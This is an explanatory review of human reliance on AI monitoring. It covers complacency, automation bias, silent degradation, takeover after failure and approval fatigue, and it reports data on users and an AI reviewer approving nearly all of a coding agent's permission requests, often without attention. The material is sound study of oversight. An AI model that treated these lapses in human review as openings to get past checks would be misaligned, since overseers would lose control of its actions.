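# Human reliance on AI monitoring, and what happens to people's awareness when the AI is overloaded, degraded or unavailable

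## What does it mean to rely on an AI to keep watch?

People have long used automatic devices such as smoke detectors, power station alarm panels and cockpit collision warnings to watch for danger. AI software now also screens medical scans, tracks the road ahead of a car, searches computer networks for intruders and checks code before it goes into use. The people who used to do this watching usually remain responsible for what happens. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, study what happens to those people's own ability to notice danger and respond to it, especially when the automatic system falls behind, works badly or stops.

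One example from network security is the security operations centre (SOC), the unit of a company or public body that monitors its computers for attacks. Detection software raises alerts, and analysts work through them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) puts the load at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real break-ins. Many of the rest correctly match a suspicious pattern but have an innocent cause. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, quote a manager whose language model kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look much like data theft.

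Suppose a hospital hands this sorting to an AI. The AI reads every event on the network (each login, each copied file, each connection to an outside address) and passes a few suspicious ones to the analyst on shift, who investigates those and doesn't see the rest. The AI is a *monitoring assistant*, an AI or other automatic system that watches for problems on a person's behalf and raises an alert when it finds one. The analyst is the *operator*, the person who relies on the assistant and must act if it fails. An operator doesn't have to be a professional, so a driver whose car watches for pedestrians is also an operator.

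AI assistants differ in how much they hide from the operator. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion for a security operations centre that gathered evidence from several systems and drafted reports, while analysts made the final decision on each alert. The hospital's AI goes further and decides which events reach a person at all. If it wrongly withholds an event, the analyst has nothing to review and so can't correct the mistake.

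In policy debates, "oversight" usually means people watching AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. At the hospital, the AI watches the network for the analyst. The two tasks still overlap, because the analyst who depends on the AI is often the only person who can judge whether it is working.

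### Situation awareness

*Situation awareness* is what the analyst knows about the state of the network at a given moment. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out the standard account in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), a model with three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next.

An operator can lose awareness at any of these levels. Suppose an intruder has stolen a nurse's password and logs in from abroad at three in the morning. If the assistant does not pass on the login, the analyst never perceives it and loses awareness at the first level. Another analyst sees the login but has not followed the night's traffic, and assumes it is a nurse on holiday checking the rota. A third works out that an intruder is inside but does not foresee that the next step will be to encrypt the patient records,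 and so leaves the backups connected to the network.

Endsley names attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness. Nobody can hold tens of thousands of alerts in mind, which is a good reason to want an assistant that filters them. But the analyst would have learned what a normal night looks like from the events the assistant discards.

Critics of the concept say it can be circular. An investigator infers from a bad response that the operator had lost awareness, then uses the lost awareness to explain the bad response. This is a serious problem for accident reports written with hindsight, but less so for experiments that question people about the situation separately from scoring their actions. Researchers still dispute how well such measures predict performance.

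Awareness matters most at the *takeover*, when the operator resumes a task from the automation. Gaube and colleagues treat sufficient awareness as a condition for a safe takeover. People who take over a task that automation had been doing tend to be slower or worse at it, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Part of the problem may be that their picture of events is out of date, which a few minutes of catching up can fix. Catching up does not reverse *deskilling*, a lasting loss of ability caused by leaving a task to automation.

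### Reliance, compliance and silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways an operator can depend on an assistant. *Compliance* is acting when the assistant raises an alert, and *reliance* is staying at ease while it is silent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes reliance as treating silence as a signal that "all is well". The hospital's analyst complies by investigating the login that the AI has flagged, and relies on the AI by writing up last week's incident during the hours when it flags nothing.

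False alarms can weaken reliance as well as compliance, although in principle compliance should depend on how often an alert turns out to be real, and reliance on how often silence coincides with safety. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some of them had an automatic aid meant to alert them when the gauge left its safe range. One version of the aid raised 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and another missed 32 of the 40 real failures. The misses appeared to reduce only reliance. The false alarms reduced both, and students who had that version steered worse even while it was silent, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. By contrast, Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots tracked better with an alert more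 prone to false alarms, but that alert also missed fewer conflicts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of false alarms.

The feedback in the joystick experiment limits how far its results apply to a hospital at night. After every trial, the screen flashed green or red to show the student whether the response was right. The students had also learned beforehand which kind of error to expect. With both, they could adjust how much they relied on an aid that missed things. An analyst gets no such signal when the assistant misses an attack, at least until the damage shows.

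This is why the danger lies mostly in reliance. An operator who investigates a false alert discovers the error, but silence gives them nothing to investigate. The assistant is equally silent when the night is peaceful, when it has missed an intruder and when it crashed an hour ago.

In a trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 security analysts each sort 25 emails as malicious or harmless. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts and short explanations, with errors planted among the verdicts, and a control group worked without them. When the agent had wrongly flagged a harmless email, the two groups made the same mistake at similar rates, 54% with the verdicts and 48% without. When it had wrongly cleared a malicious email, the analysts who saw the verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group.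 That gap of 29 percentage points is large, even though some deference was reasonable, since each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email and those with the agent had been told that its clean verdicts were 95% correct.

Bono concludes that analysts may as well not see the emails that the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it anyway. The product already closed those emails without showing them to anyone. The trial gives this policy decent support. With an accurate agent, the analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and even with an agent that missed one threat in five, Bono found no statistically significant drop in the share caught. But if the agent later gets worse, nobody will be reading the emails that would show it.

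Practitioners share the worry. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, all with some experience of language models in security work, and over-reliance received the highest risk rating, five, in almost every interview. One security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The interviews don't measure how often over-reliance happens, but one manager described a plausible way it could develop. Because the tool works, people skip the review once to make things easier, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody remembers delegating to it.

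When a very good AI assistant raises no alarm, it is sensible to stay at ease. Reliance becomes a fault when people check an automatic system less often than its real reliability warrants. This is *complacency*, which psychologists have produced many times in the laboratory.

### Occupied, degraded and unavailable

"Failure" covers several conditions that call for different remedies. An assistant is *occupied* when it works properly but has more to watch than it can process in time. It is *degraded* when it still runs but detects less than usual because of a fault, missing data or a weaker configuration. It is *unavailable* when it does not run or the operator cannot reach it. More computing power would help an occupied assistant but not one that is missing data. In each case, the operator may or may not know that the assistant is in that condition.

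| Condition of the assistant | The operator is told | The operator is not told |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied | The console shows a backlog of 40 minutes | Events pile up unread while the alert list stays empty |
| Degraded | A notice names the two wards whose logs have stopped arriving | The logs stop arriving, and the assistant goes on reading the others |
| Unavailable | The assistant crashes and an alarm sounds | The assistant crashes and its last screen stays up, showing no alerts |

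The right-hand column shows the cases of *silent degradation*, a reduction in monitoring that the operator is not told about and cannot see. To the analyst, all three look like a quiet night. Engineers have a standard remedy for the bottom case, the *heartbeat*, which is a regular signal that a system is working. If the signal stops, an alarm goes off. A heartbeat helps less in the middle row, because an assistant that has lost half its data can still send the signal on schedule.

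Particle physicists face the same problem with machines that can wreck themselves. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva. In the scheme it describes, the facility may run only while its protection functions grant a permit. If a function breaks but its permit stays on, the facility can keep running without anyone realising that the protection is gone. In a fail-safe design, the fault itself withdraws the permit, which stops the hazardous operation.

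When a check cannot run, a *fail-open* system lets the activity continue unchecked, and a *fail-closed* system stops it. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues software weaknesses, lists failing open as one because it gives administrators "a false sense of security". It attributes the weakness to the wish to keep a product running with little support. Failing closed has drawbacks too. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a software layer that supervises AI agents with physical bodies, such as robots. If the layer crashes, every action halts by default, and the paper acknowledges that a halt may itself cause failures when time is short. A hospital could hardly disconnect its network each time its monitoring AI stopped. An assistant that only advises fails open unless somebody designs it otherwise, because logins and file transfers continue whether or not anything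 is monitoring them.

Some invented figures help show how much people can infer from the assistant's silence in each condition. At the hospital, a threat arises in 1 hour out of 100. The assistant catches 95% of threats when it is whole, meaning that it works as designed, and 20% when it is degraded. The 95% rate is generous compared with *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, where the supervising layer caught about 61% of violations in the paper's own evaluation. Realistic rates for network security are hard to find. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of 87 core studies, found only 9 that used real alert data from operations centres or a working deployment. The others relied on public benchmarks, simulations or limited data.

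### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the founding statement of the problem, describes industrial plants whose designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These are mostly rare, difficult interventions, and operators no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them for such tasks.

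Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, describes the consequences for skill, knowledge and attention. Physical skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice and make the process oscillate around its target. Knowledge that people seldom use becomes hard to recall. Something has usually already gone wrong when an operator takes over, so the operator needs more skill than on an average day. Operators of manually run plants would arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must step in at once has to act on very little information.

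Watching the automation does not keep a person ready either. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but somebody must then notice when the alarm stops working, and operators will not be checking it after a long period of good service. Making them keep a log is a poor remedy, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. It is harder still for operators to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, since it was installed because it makes those decisions better than a person can.

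Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide the trend until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore considers gradual decline under strain a hazard, though engineers often admire it.

The paper is a short conceptual argument and reports no experiment. It makes exceptions for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down, which should shut themselves down, and for failures that unfold within seconds, which only an automatic response can handle. The argument applies in full to processes that somebody has to keep going, such as an aircraft in flight, and a hospital network is one of these. In one respect the analyst's position may be worse than that of the operators Bainbridge had in mind, many of whom had once run their plants by hand. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying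 on skills that later generations of operators would not have. An analyst who joins a centre where the AI already does the sorting belongs to such a generation. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person to step in, may demand the greatest investment in training people to do so.

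## Why do people watch less when an AI is watching for them?

The hospital's analyst has an incident report to finish, and the assistant has been right for months. Each check of the raw traffic interrupts the report and turns up nothing, so the analyst checks less often. Psychologists have reproduced this drop in attention in laboratory experiments with automation that kept running and missed only some of the problems.

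### The flight-simulation experiments

The best-known experiments come from the Catholic University of America in Washington, where the psychologist Raja Parasuraman ran a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults three jobs at once. Participants kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels steady, and supervised four gauges that software was also monitoring. When the software caught a fault, a red light came on and the software fixed it in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the straying pointer and press a key.

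Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants the software was consistent, catching either 14 of the 16 in every block or 9 in every block. For the rest it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. At first, both groups caught roughly the same share of the faults the software missed. After the fourth block, people with the changeable software were catching more than 80% of them, while the share caught by people with the consistent software stayed low. Both groups had detected faults at similar, high rates when they watched the gauges without help, so a difference in ability does not explain the gap.

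The quality of the consistent software made no detectable difference to how well people watched. People whose software missed seven faults in a block watched about as poorly as people whose software missed two, although they had far more chances to learn that watching was useful. The experiment had only 24 people spread over four versions of the software, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of consistency from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". According to this idea, people form an attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and each later encounter that goes the same way reinforces that attitude. If the software's performance keeps changing, their attitude stays unsettled.

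*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) gives some support to an explanation based on learning. It describes a simulated network of simple connected units that reproduces both the decline in monitoring and the benefit of varying reliability. Researchers already knew those results, so the match shows only that such a mechanism could produce them.

The effect also depended on having something else to do, as the analyst with a report to write does. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with a total of 40 people, who each completed four half-hour sessions. When people also had to manage the joystick and the fuel, those with consistent software became substantially worse at catching its misses after about 20 minutes. When the gauges were their only task, people caught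 the misses very efficiently, whether or not the software was consistent.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review tied complacency to *automation bias*, the tendency to let an aid's advice replace one's own judgement. Automation bias produces omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both complacency and bias largely to where people direct their attention. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A hospital that reminds its analysts to stay alert, or adds a second analyst to the shift, should therefore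 not expect much from either measure alone.

### When there is almost nothing to find

Even the better software in the simulation left two faults for the participant to find every ten minutes. At the rates assumed earlier, the hospital's assistant misses only one threat every 2,000 hours, or about 250 eight-hour shifts, so an analyst could work for a year without having one to find. The good results from participants who had only the gauges to watch are therefore weak evidence that even an analyst with no other work would catch the threats the assistant misses.

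Watching for rare events is difficult with or without automation. Psychologists call the decline in detection over a watch the *vigilance decrement*, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective attention came from research on it. They disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to mindlessness, meaning that a monotonous task stops engaging people and they carry on by routine. Grier (2003) argues instead that sustained watching takes effort and drains a limited capacity. In the studies that Grier cites, people reported worse moods, restlessness, fatigue, sleepiness and headaches as a watch went on, and they rated the workload as substantial. These reports do not settle the dispute, because boredom can also make people restless and sleepy, but they are evidence against the common assumption that an operator with a quiet screen is having an easy time. If watching is tiring and unpleasant,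 an operator will welcome other work, such as an incident report.

### When it makes sense to stop checking

The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that watching less can be sensible rather than a human weakness. An operator with several things to watch cannot look at all of them all the time and should look less often at whatever seldom goes wrong, so even a sensible operator will sometimes miss a fault while looking elsewhere. To show complacency, an experimenter has to establish how often the operator should have looked and then show that the operator looked less often. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that the word blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

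The hospital example shows when checking is worthwhile. Suppose that reading through the past hour's events by hand takes working time worth 10, and that a missed threat does 10,000 in damage. Suppose also, optimistically, that a check always finds a threat in time to stop it. With no assistant, a threat is waiting in one hour out of 100, so an hourly check saves 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 on average. A fully working assistant has already caught 95% of threats, so a check saves only 5 on average. If the assistant is degraded and catches only 20%, a check saves 80.

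| Assistant | Chance that an hour holds a threat nobody has flagged | Average saving from a check | Saving minus the cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 100 | +90 |
| Whole | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | −5 |
| Degraded | 1 in 125 | 80 | +70 |

When the assistant is working properly, the analyst who checks every hour wastes 5 an hour, and is right to stop. Then one night the logs from two wards stop arriving, which degrades the assistant. From then on, not checking costs the hospital an average of 70 an hour. The analyst should now start checking again but cannot tell that anything has changed, because the alert list is empty, as it was on most nights before the fault.

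A little doubt about the assistant would be enough to justify checking. If *p* is the probability that the assistant is degraded, a check saves 5 + 75*p* on average, which exceeds its cost of 10 once *p* is above one in fifteen. But checking gives the analyst little reason to think the probability is that high. Even with a degraded assistant, only one hourly check in 125 would find a threat that the assistant had missed. An analyst could check every hour for two weeks of shifts, find nothing, and conclude that the assistant was working properly.

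Complacency means checking less than the assistant's actual reliability warrants, so the analyst becomes complacent as soon as the logs stop, while checking just as much as before. The term is therefore a poor guide to whether the person was careless.

Investigators often use "complacency" as though it were an explanation. Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that it examined back to 2005. In one near miss outside Doncaster in 2015, the team had walked back from the site unharmed before lunch with trains still running, and assumed that they could do the same afterwards. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor, but their inference from one uneventful walk explains the mistake better than that label does. Alberdi (2009) argues similarly that whether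 people rely on a computer aid at a given moment depends on their skill, the aid's design and the decision they face, and that the word "complacency" can obscure all of these.

The objection has some force against the flight simulation. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to catch any faults the software missed. A missed fault cleared itself after ten seconds and did not harm the simulated aircraft. Participants who mostly ignored the gauges may have been following the first instruction and neglecting the second.

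*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* set out to measure what Moray and Inagaki had asked for. It calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind and compares earlier participants with that standard. People with consistent, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but their efficiency improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have reduced it. In the model, unlike in the hospital example, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. Whether reliability should change how people check therefore evidently depends on the task's penalties for checking and for missing a problem.

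The experiments show that people find fewer of an assistant's misses when it behaves consistently and they have other work to do. Whether those people were at fault is much less clear. For the hospital, fault matters mainly in deciding how to respond, since an analyst who made a sensible decision based on outdated information needs better information more than a reprimand.

### Protecting one's own inbox

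People face the same choice when they have only themselves to protect. Someone could check the sender's address on every email, but once a filter has removed most of the fraudulent messages, each check is less likely to catch one. In Bono's trial at Microsoft, analysts deferred to the AI agent's clean verdicts within a single batch of 25 emails, too soon for trust to have built up over months of good service. Being told in advance that those verdicts were usually right may have been enough to make them defer.

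Detection did not drop significantly with the less reliable agent, but this does not necessarily mean that analysts looked harder to make up for its errors. A person who accepted every verdict from an agent that missed one threat in five would still catch 80% of the threats.

Bono ran a short trial with professional analysts whose only task was to judge emails. Ordinary users also have to answer their emails, and the flight simulation suggests that this second task would draw their attention further from the threats. But their own money may be at stake, which gives them more reason to look. The trial cannot show which effect is stronger.

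### Approval fatigue

The same withdrawal of attention occurs when a person has to supervise an AI directly. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, can write software, run commands and delete files on a user's computer. Many stop and ask permission before a step that might do damage. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user must then judge whether each step is safe while pursuing a goal of their own. That is close to the position of the participant with the joystick and the gauges. Their position paper does not measure how attentive users are, but the companies that make the agents have begun to publish figures.

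In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, warned of "approval fatigue", in which users who constantly click "approve" may stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In Anthropic's own use, confining the agent to a restricted area of the computer had cut the number of permission requests by 84%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in 2026, reported that users accept 93% of permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gave the figure as 97%. Users were evidently still willing to refuse the agent, since they rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, but a plan invites disagreement about taste and method, whereas most single commands are routine.

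A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because a careful reviewer will approve nearly every request if nearly all of them are harmless. In OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, a second AI can review the agent's requests in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this AI reviewer approved about 99% of requests, a rate that tiredness cannot explain. They also say that human users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, through lack of expertise, fatigue or both.

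Whether careful reading is worthwhile depends on how many requests are bad. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI's use, the AI reviewer rejected 7 of 720 requests. At the hospital's invented prices, reading all 720 carefully would cost 7,200, which would be worthwhile if it prevented even one serious mistake. But the person clicking through them would find nothing wrong with about 99 in every 100, so reading them would seem pointless.

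Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the right answer was known. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

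Some of that decline may reflect differences between testers, since those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with no files of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. Even so, testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands near the beginning, when they were still fresh, so fatigue cannot account for most of the failures. Many of them probably never treated the requests as decisions they had to make.

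People who have used an agent over a longer period also tend to check it less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article on an Anthropic study of its users, reports that newcomers to Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. This fits the idea that people stop checking an agent that has worked well for them, but users whose early sessions went badly may have quit well before their 750th, leaving a more trusting group among the experienced users.

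Many users go further and approve the agent's actions in advance. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Such a rule may reflect a fair judgement of the agent when the user writes it, but it stays in force when the user gives the agent a riskier task, and no request then appears to prompt the user to reconsider.

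## What happens when the AI stops and a person must take over?

Suppose the hospital's assistant crashes at three in the morning and an alarm sounds. The analyst puts the incident report aside and knows at once that nothing is sorting the alerts any more. An announced failure like this is the easiest kind to deal with because nobody has to discover it. But the out-of-the-loop problem remains, and most of the difficulty is in getting from the alarm to a useful response.

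### The steps of a takeover

In slides on automation, Endsley divides the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and working out what state things are in. The alarm handles detection, but the analyst must then find out what the assistant was doing when it stopped. It might have been holding back a suspicious login while it gathered more evidence, or it might just have cut a laptop off from the network, which the analyst could mistake for an attacker's work. Next, the analyst has to work out which machines have been busy that night and whether anything in the past few hours makes the next alert more worrying. The analyst needs all this information to choose sensibly between restarting the assistant, waking a colleague and disconnecting the backups, although carrying out the choice takes only a few clicks.

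The analyst can't take over all of the assistant's job. If the network produces 24,000 alerts a day, that is 1,000 an hour, and someone who gives each alert one minute will read 60 of them and leave 940 unread. Choosing the right 60 depends on knowing what is unusual tonight, but the analyst has spent the night writing a report and hasn't been following the alerts.

An AI agent that stops halfway through a task may leave half-finished changes behind. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that agentic systems erode operators' understanding of what the system is doing and leave them less time to intervene. They warn against assuming that a system is under human oversight just because an operator is present. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices but left the human side for later work because assessing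 it requires studies of people. The effects on operators that they describe are therefore not yet measured, and the existing measurements come from older, simpler automation.

### The navigation experiment

Much of the later research starts from an experiment that Endsley and Esin Kiris reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They had people make a series of route decisions in a car navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision, did a different share of the work for each group.

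| Level of control | What the expert system did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Made every decision |
| Decision support | Recommended an option | Decided and carried it out |
| Consensual | Chose an option and carried it out if the person agreed | Gave or refused consent |
| Monitored | Chose an option and carried it out unless the person objected | Could veto |
| Full automation | Chose and carried out | Watched |

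The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided. Endsley and Kiris timed these decisions and asked people about both the facts of the situation and what those facts meant for the journey.

Just after the automation failed, people who had been working with it took longer to decide, and the groups with low awareness were also slow. People with the automation knew the basic facts (the first level of awareness in Endsley's model) about as well as those who had done everything by hand, but they understood less of what those facts meant (the second level). People who had kept part of the decision for themselves lost less awareness than those who had only watched.

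Endsley and Kiris called the change from active to passive processing the most likely cause. Someone who has to choose a route compares the options and works out the consequences, whereas someone who watches a program choose can read the same screen without doing any of that. Endsley and Kiris also considered inattention, but people who had stopped paying attention should have lost track of the facts as well. Hidden information could also have been the cause, since automation often hides it, but here the displays gave people what they would have had under manual control.

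They reached that conclusion by elimination and did not observe the processing itself. Low awareness and slow decisions occurred together, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other, since both could result from being out of practice at the choice. Still, the result casts doubt on telling operators to watch more carefully as a solution, because these people apparently had been watching and still had low awareness.

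*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, a follow-up by Kaber and Endsley (1997), compared ten ways of sharing control between a person and a computer. They differed in who did the monitoring, generated options, selected one and carried it out. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. In some sessions, control returned to the student three times, at random moments, for a minute each time. In others, the screen froze while the students answered questions about it. While the automation worked, students eliminated the most boxes when the computer only helped to carry out their choices.

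In a fuller account published in 1999, Endsley and Kaber reported that students who had received this same help, with the computer carrying out the task, recovered worse when the computer stopped. Yet awareness was higher when the computer selected the options. If lost awareness fully explained the out-of-the-loop problem, awareness and recovery should have risen and fallen together, but in this task they did not.

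Passive watching impairs professionals as well as students. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites two studies of air traffic controllers. In one, controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting aircraft on conflicting paths. In the other, passive controllers answered questions about the traffic more slowly and remembered less of it as the traffic grew heavier.

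### The lumberjack effect

If doing less of a task leaves people less ready to resume it, then better automation should make failures harder to handle. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. The claim is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

The *degree of automation* rises when automation helps with a later stage of a person's thinking or takes over more of the work within a stage. Teaching slides published by NASA explain this with a cockpit aid for avoiding collisions. At the low end, the aid displays all the nearby aircraft. A more automated version displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. A version that helps with a later stage suggests courses of action, such as climbing or turning left. At the highest degree, the aid tells the pilot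 to climb or makes the aircraft climb.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A pilot's performance seems to suffer little when an aid that points out dangerous aircraft fails, but more if the aid had also been deciding how to respond. The analysis combined results by their statistical significance, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

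Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the pattern would hold outside the laboratory. They tested it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a working control room. The predicted trade-offs did not appear, and awareness rose with the degree of automation instead of falling. They concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer people who design complex systems.

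Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis, pointed out in their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that nobody had planned the nuclear study as a test of the model. Its automation was a computerised system that helped operators work through operating procedures but did not run the plant for them. If an aid leaves people doing most of the thinking, its failure shouldn't hurt them much, and the model would not predict that it does.

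Endsley continued the criticism of the study's measure of awareness in a 2024 commentary, objecting that nobody had validated the questionnaire that Jamieson and Skraaning used. In a rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson replied that no measure of situation awareness is valid enough for process control, despite repeated efforts to produce one. That is a fair defence against being singled out, but if they are right, the reversed result for awareness is weak evidence, as is any other result for awareness in a control room, including one that favoured the model.

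The rejoinder makes a stronger point about how researchers stage failures. In most experiments the automation stops or errs a fixed number of times at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. Loft, a psychologist who has run such experiments, contrasts them with aviation and defence work, where operators learn which circumstances make their equipment fail and can anticipate failures. Staff of the US nuclear regulator also commented that results from simple multi-task experiments generally don't predict how people perform with automation in complex plants.

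Neither side has disproved the other's findings in the setting where they were made. The 18 experiments make it reasonable to expect that people will have trouble when automation that has been choosing actions suddenly stops, particularly if they have little experience of the task. They don't show that every increase in automation makes a professional crew perform worse when it fails. One nuclear study with a modest aid can't show that professionals are unaffected either, and the results for air traffic controllers suggest that they are affected.

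The hospital's analyst can lose the first level of awareness as well as the second, because the analyst lacks some of the facts, whereas the people who only watched in the navigation experiment still had them all on their screens. An assistant that sorts alerts may therefore be less safe than the distinction Onnasch and colleagues drew suggests. Their distinction puts it in the apparently safer group because it analyses information and leaves the action to the analyst.

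### Hands on the wheel

Researchers have measured takeover far more often in cars than in any other setting. Under *conditional automation*, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals. Researchers usually measure the time from that signal to the driver's first intervention.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gathered results from 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual conditions ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded sooner in urgent situations and when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. They responded later when they had been holding a device or looking away from the road.

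Because urgency affects how quickly people take over, the 2.7 seconds partly reflects the emergencies that experimenters chose. In an earlier simulator study with no emergency, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let drivers take over at their own pace, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A quick response in an urgent test shows how fast people can take over, but not how much time they would like to have.

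Weaver and DeLucia (2022) combined experiments on conditional automation and found that drivers took over less well when they had less time or when another task had occupied their eyes and hands. Kanaan and Donmez (2024), as reported by Skraaning and Jamieson, reviewed 164 driving studies and classified 93 staged failures. About 88% of the failures involved the automation entering an unexpected or hidden mode, and many studies used similar takeover scenarios. Only two studies staged a failure in which the components worked as intended but the system as a whole went wrong. Thousands of timed takeovers may therefore provide little evidence about the variety of failures on real roads.

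Other industries have less evidence on takeovers. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) reports expert opinion on what would force an automated ocean-going ship to call for help and how long a person would then need. Takeover times from cars would hardly apply, because a ship responds slowly and an officer may have to understand the movements of several other vessels before changing course.

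Drivers can be ready to steer well before they understand the situation. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) had drivers in a simulator write emails, read the news or watch a video before they had to take over. These tasks hardly changed how quickly the drivers got ready to steer, but distracted drivers then controlled the car less well. Returning their hands to the wheel appeared to be almost a reflex, while working out what was happening on the road still took attention.

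Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) came closer to measuring how long awareness itself takes to recover. They showed 34 people 1- to 20-second animated clips of a three-lane road, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

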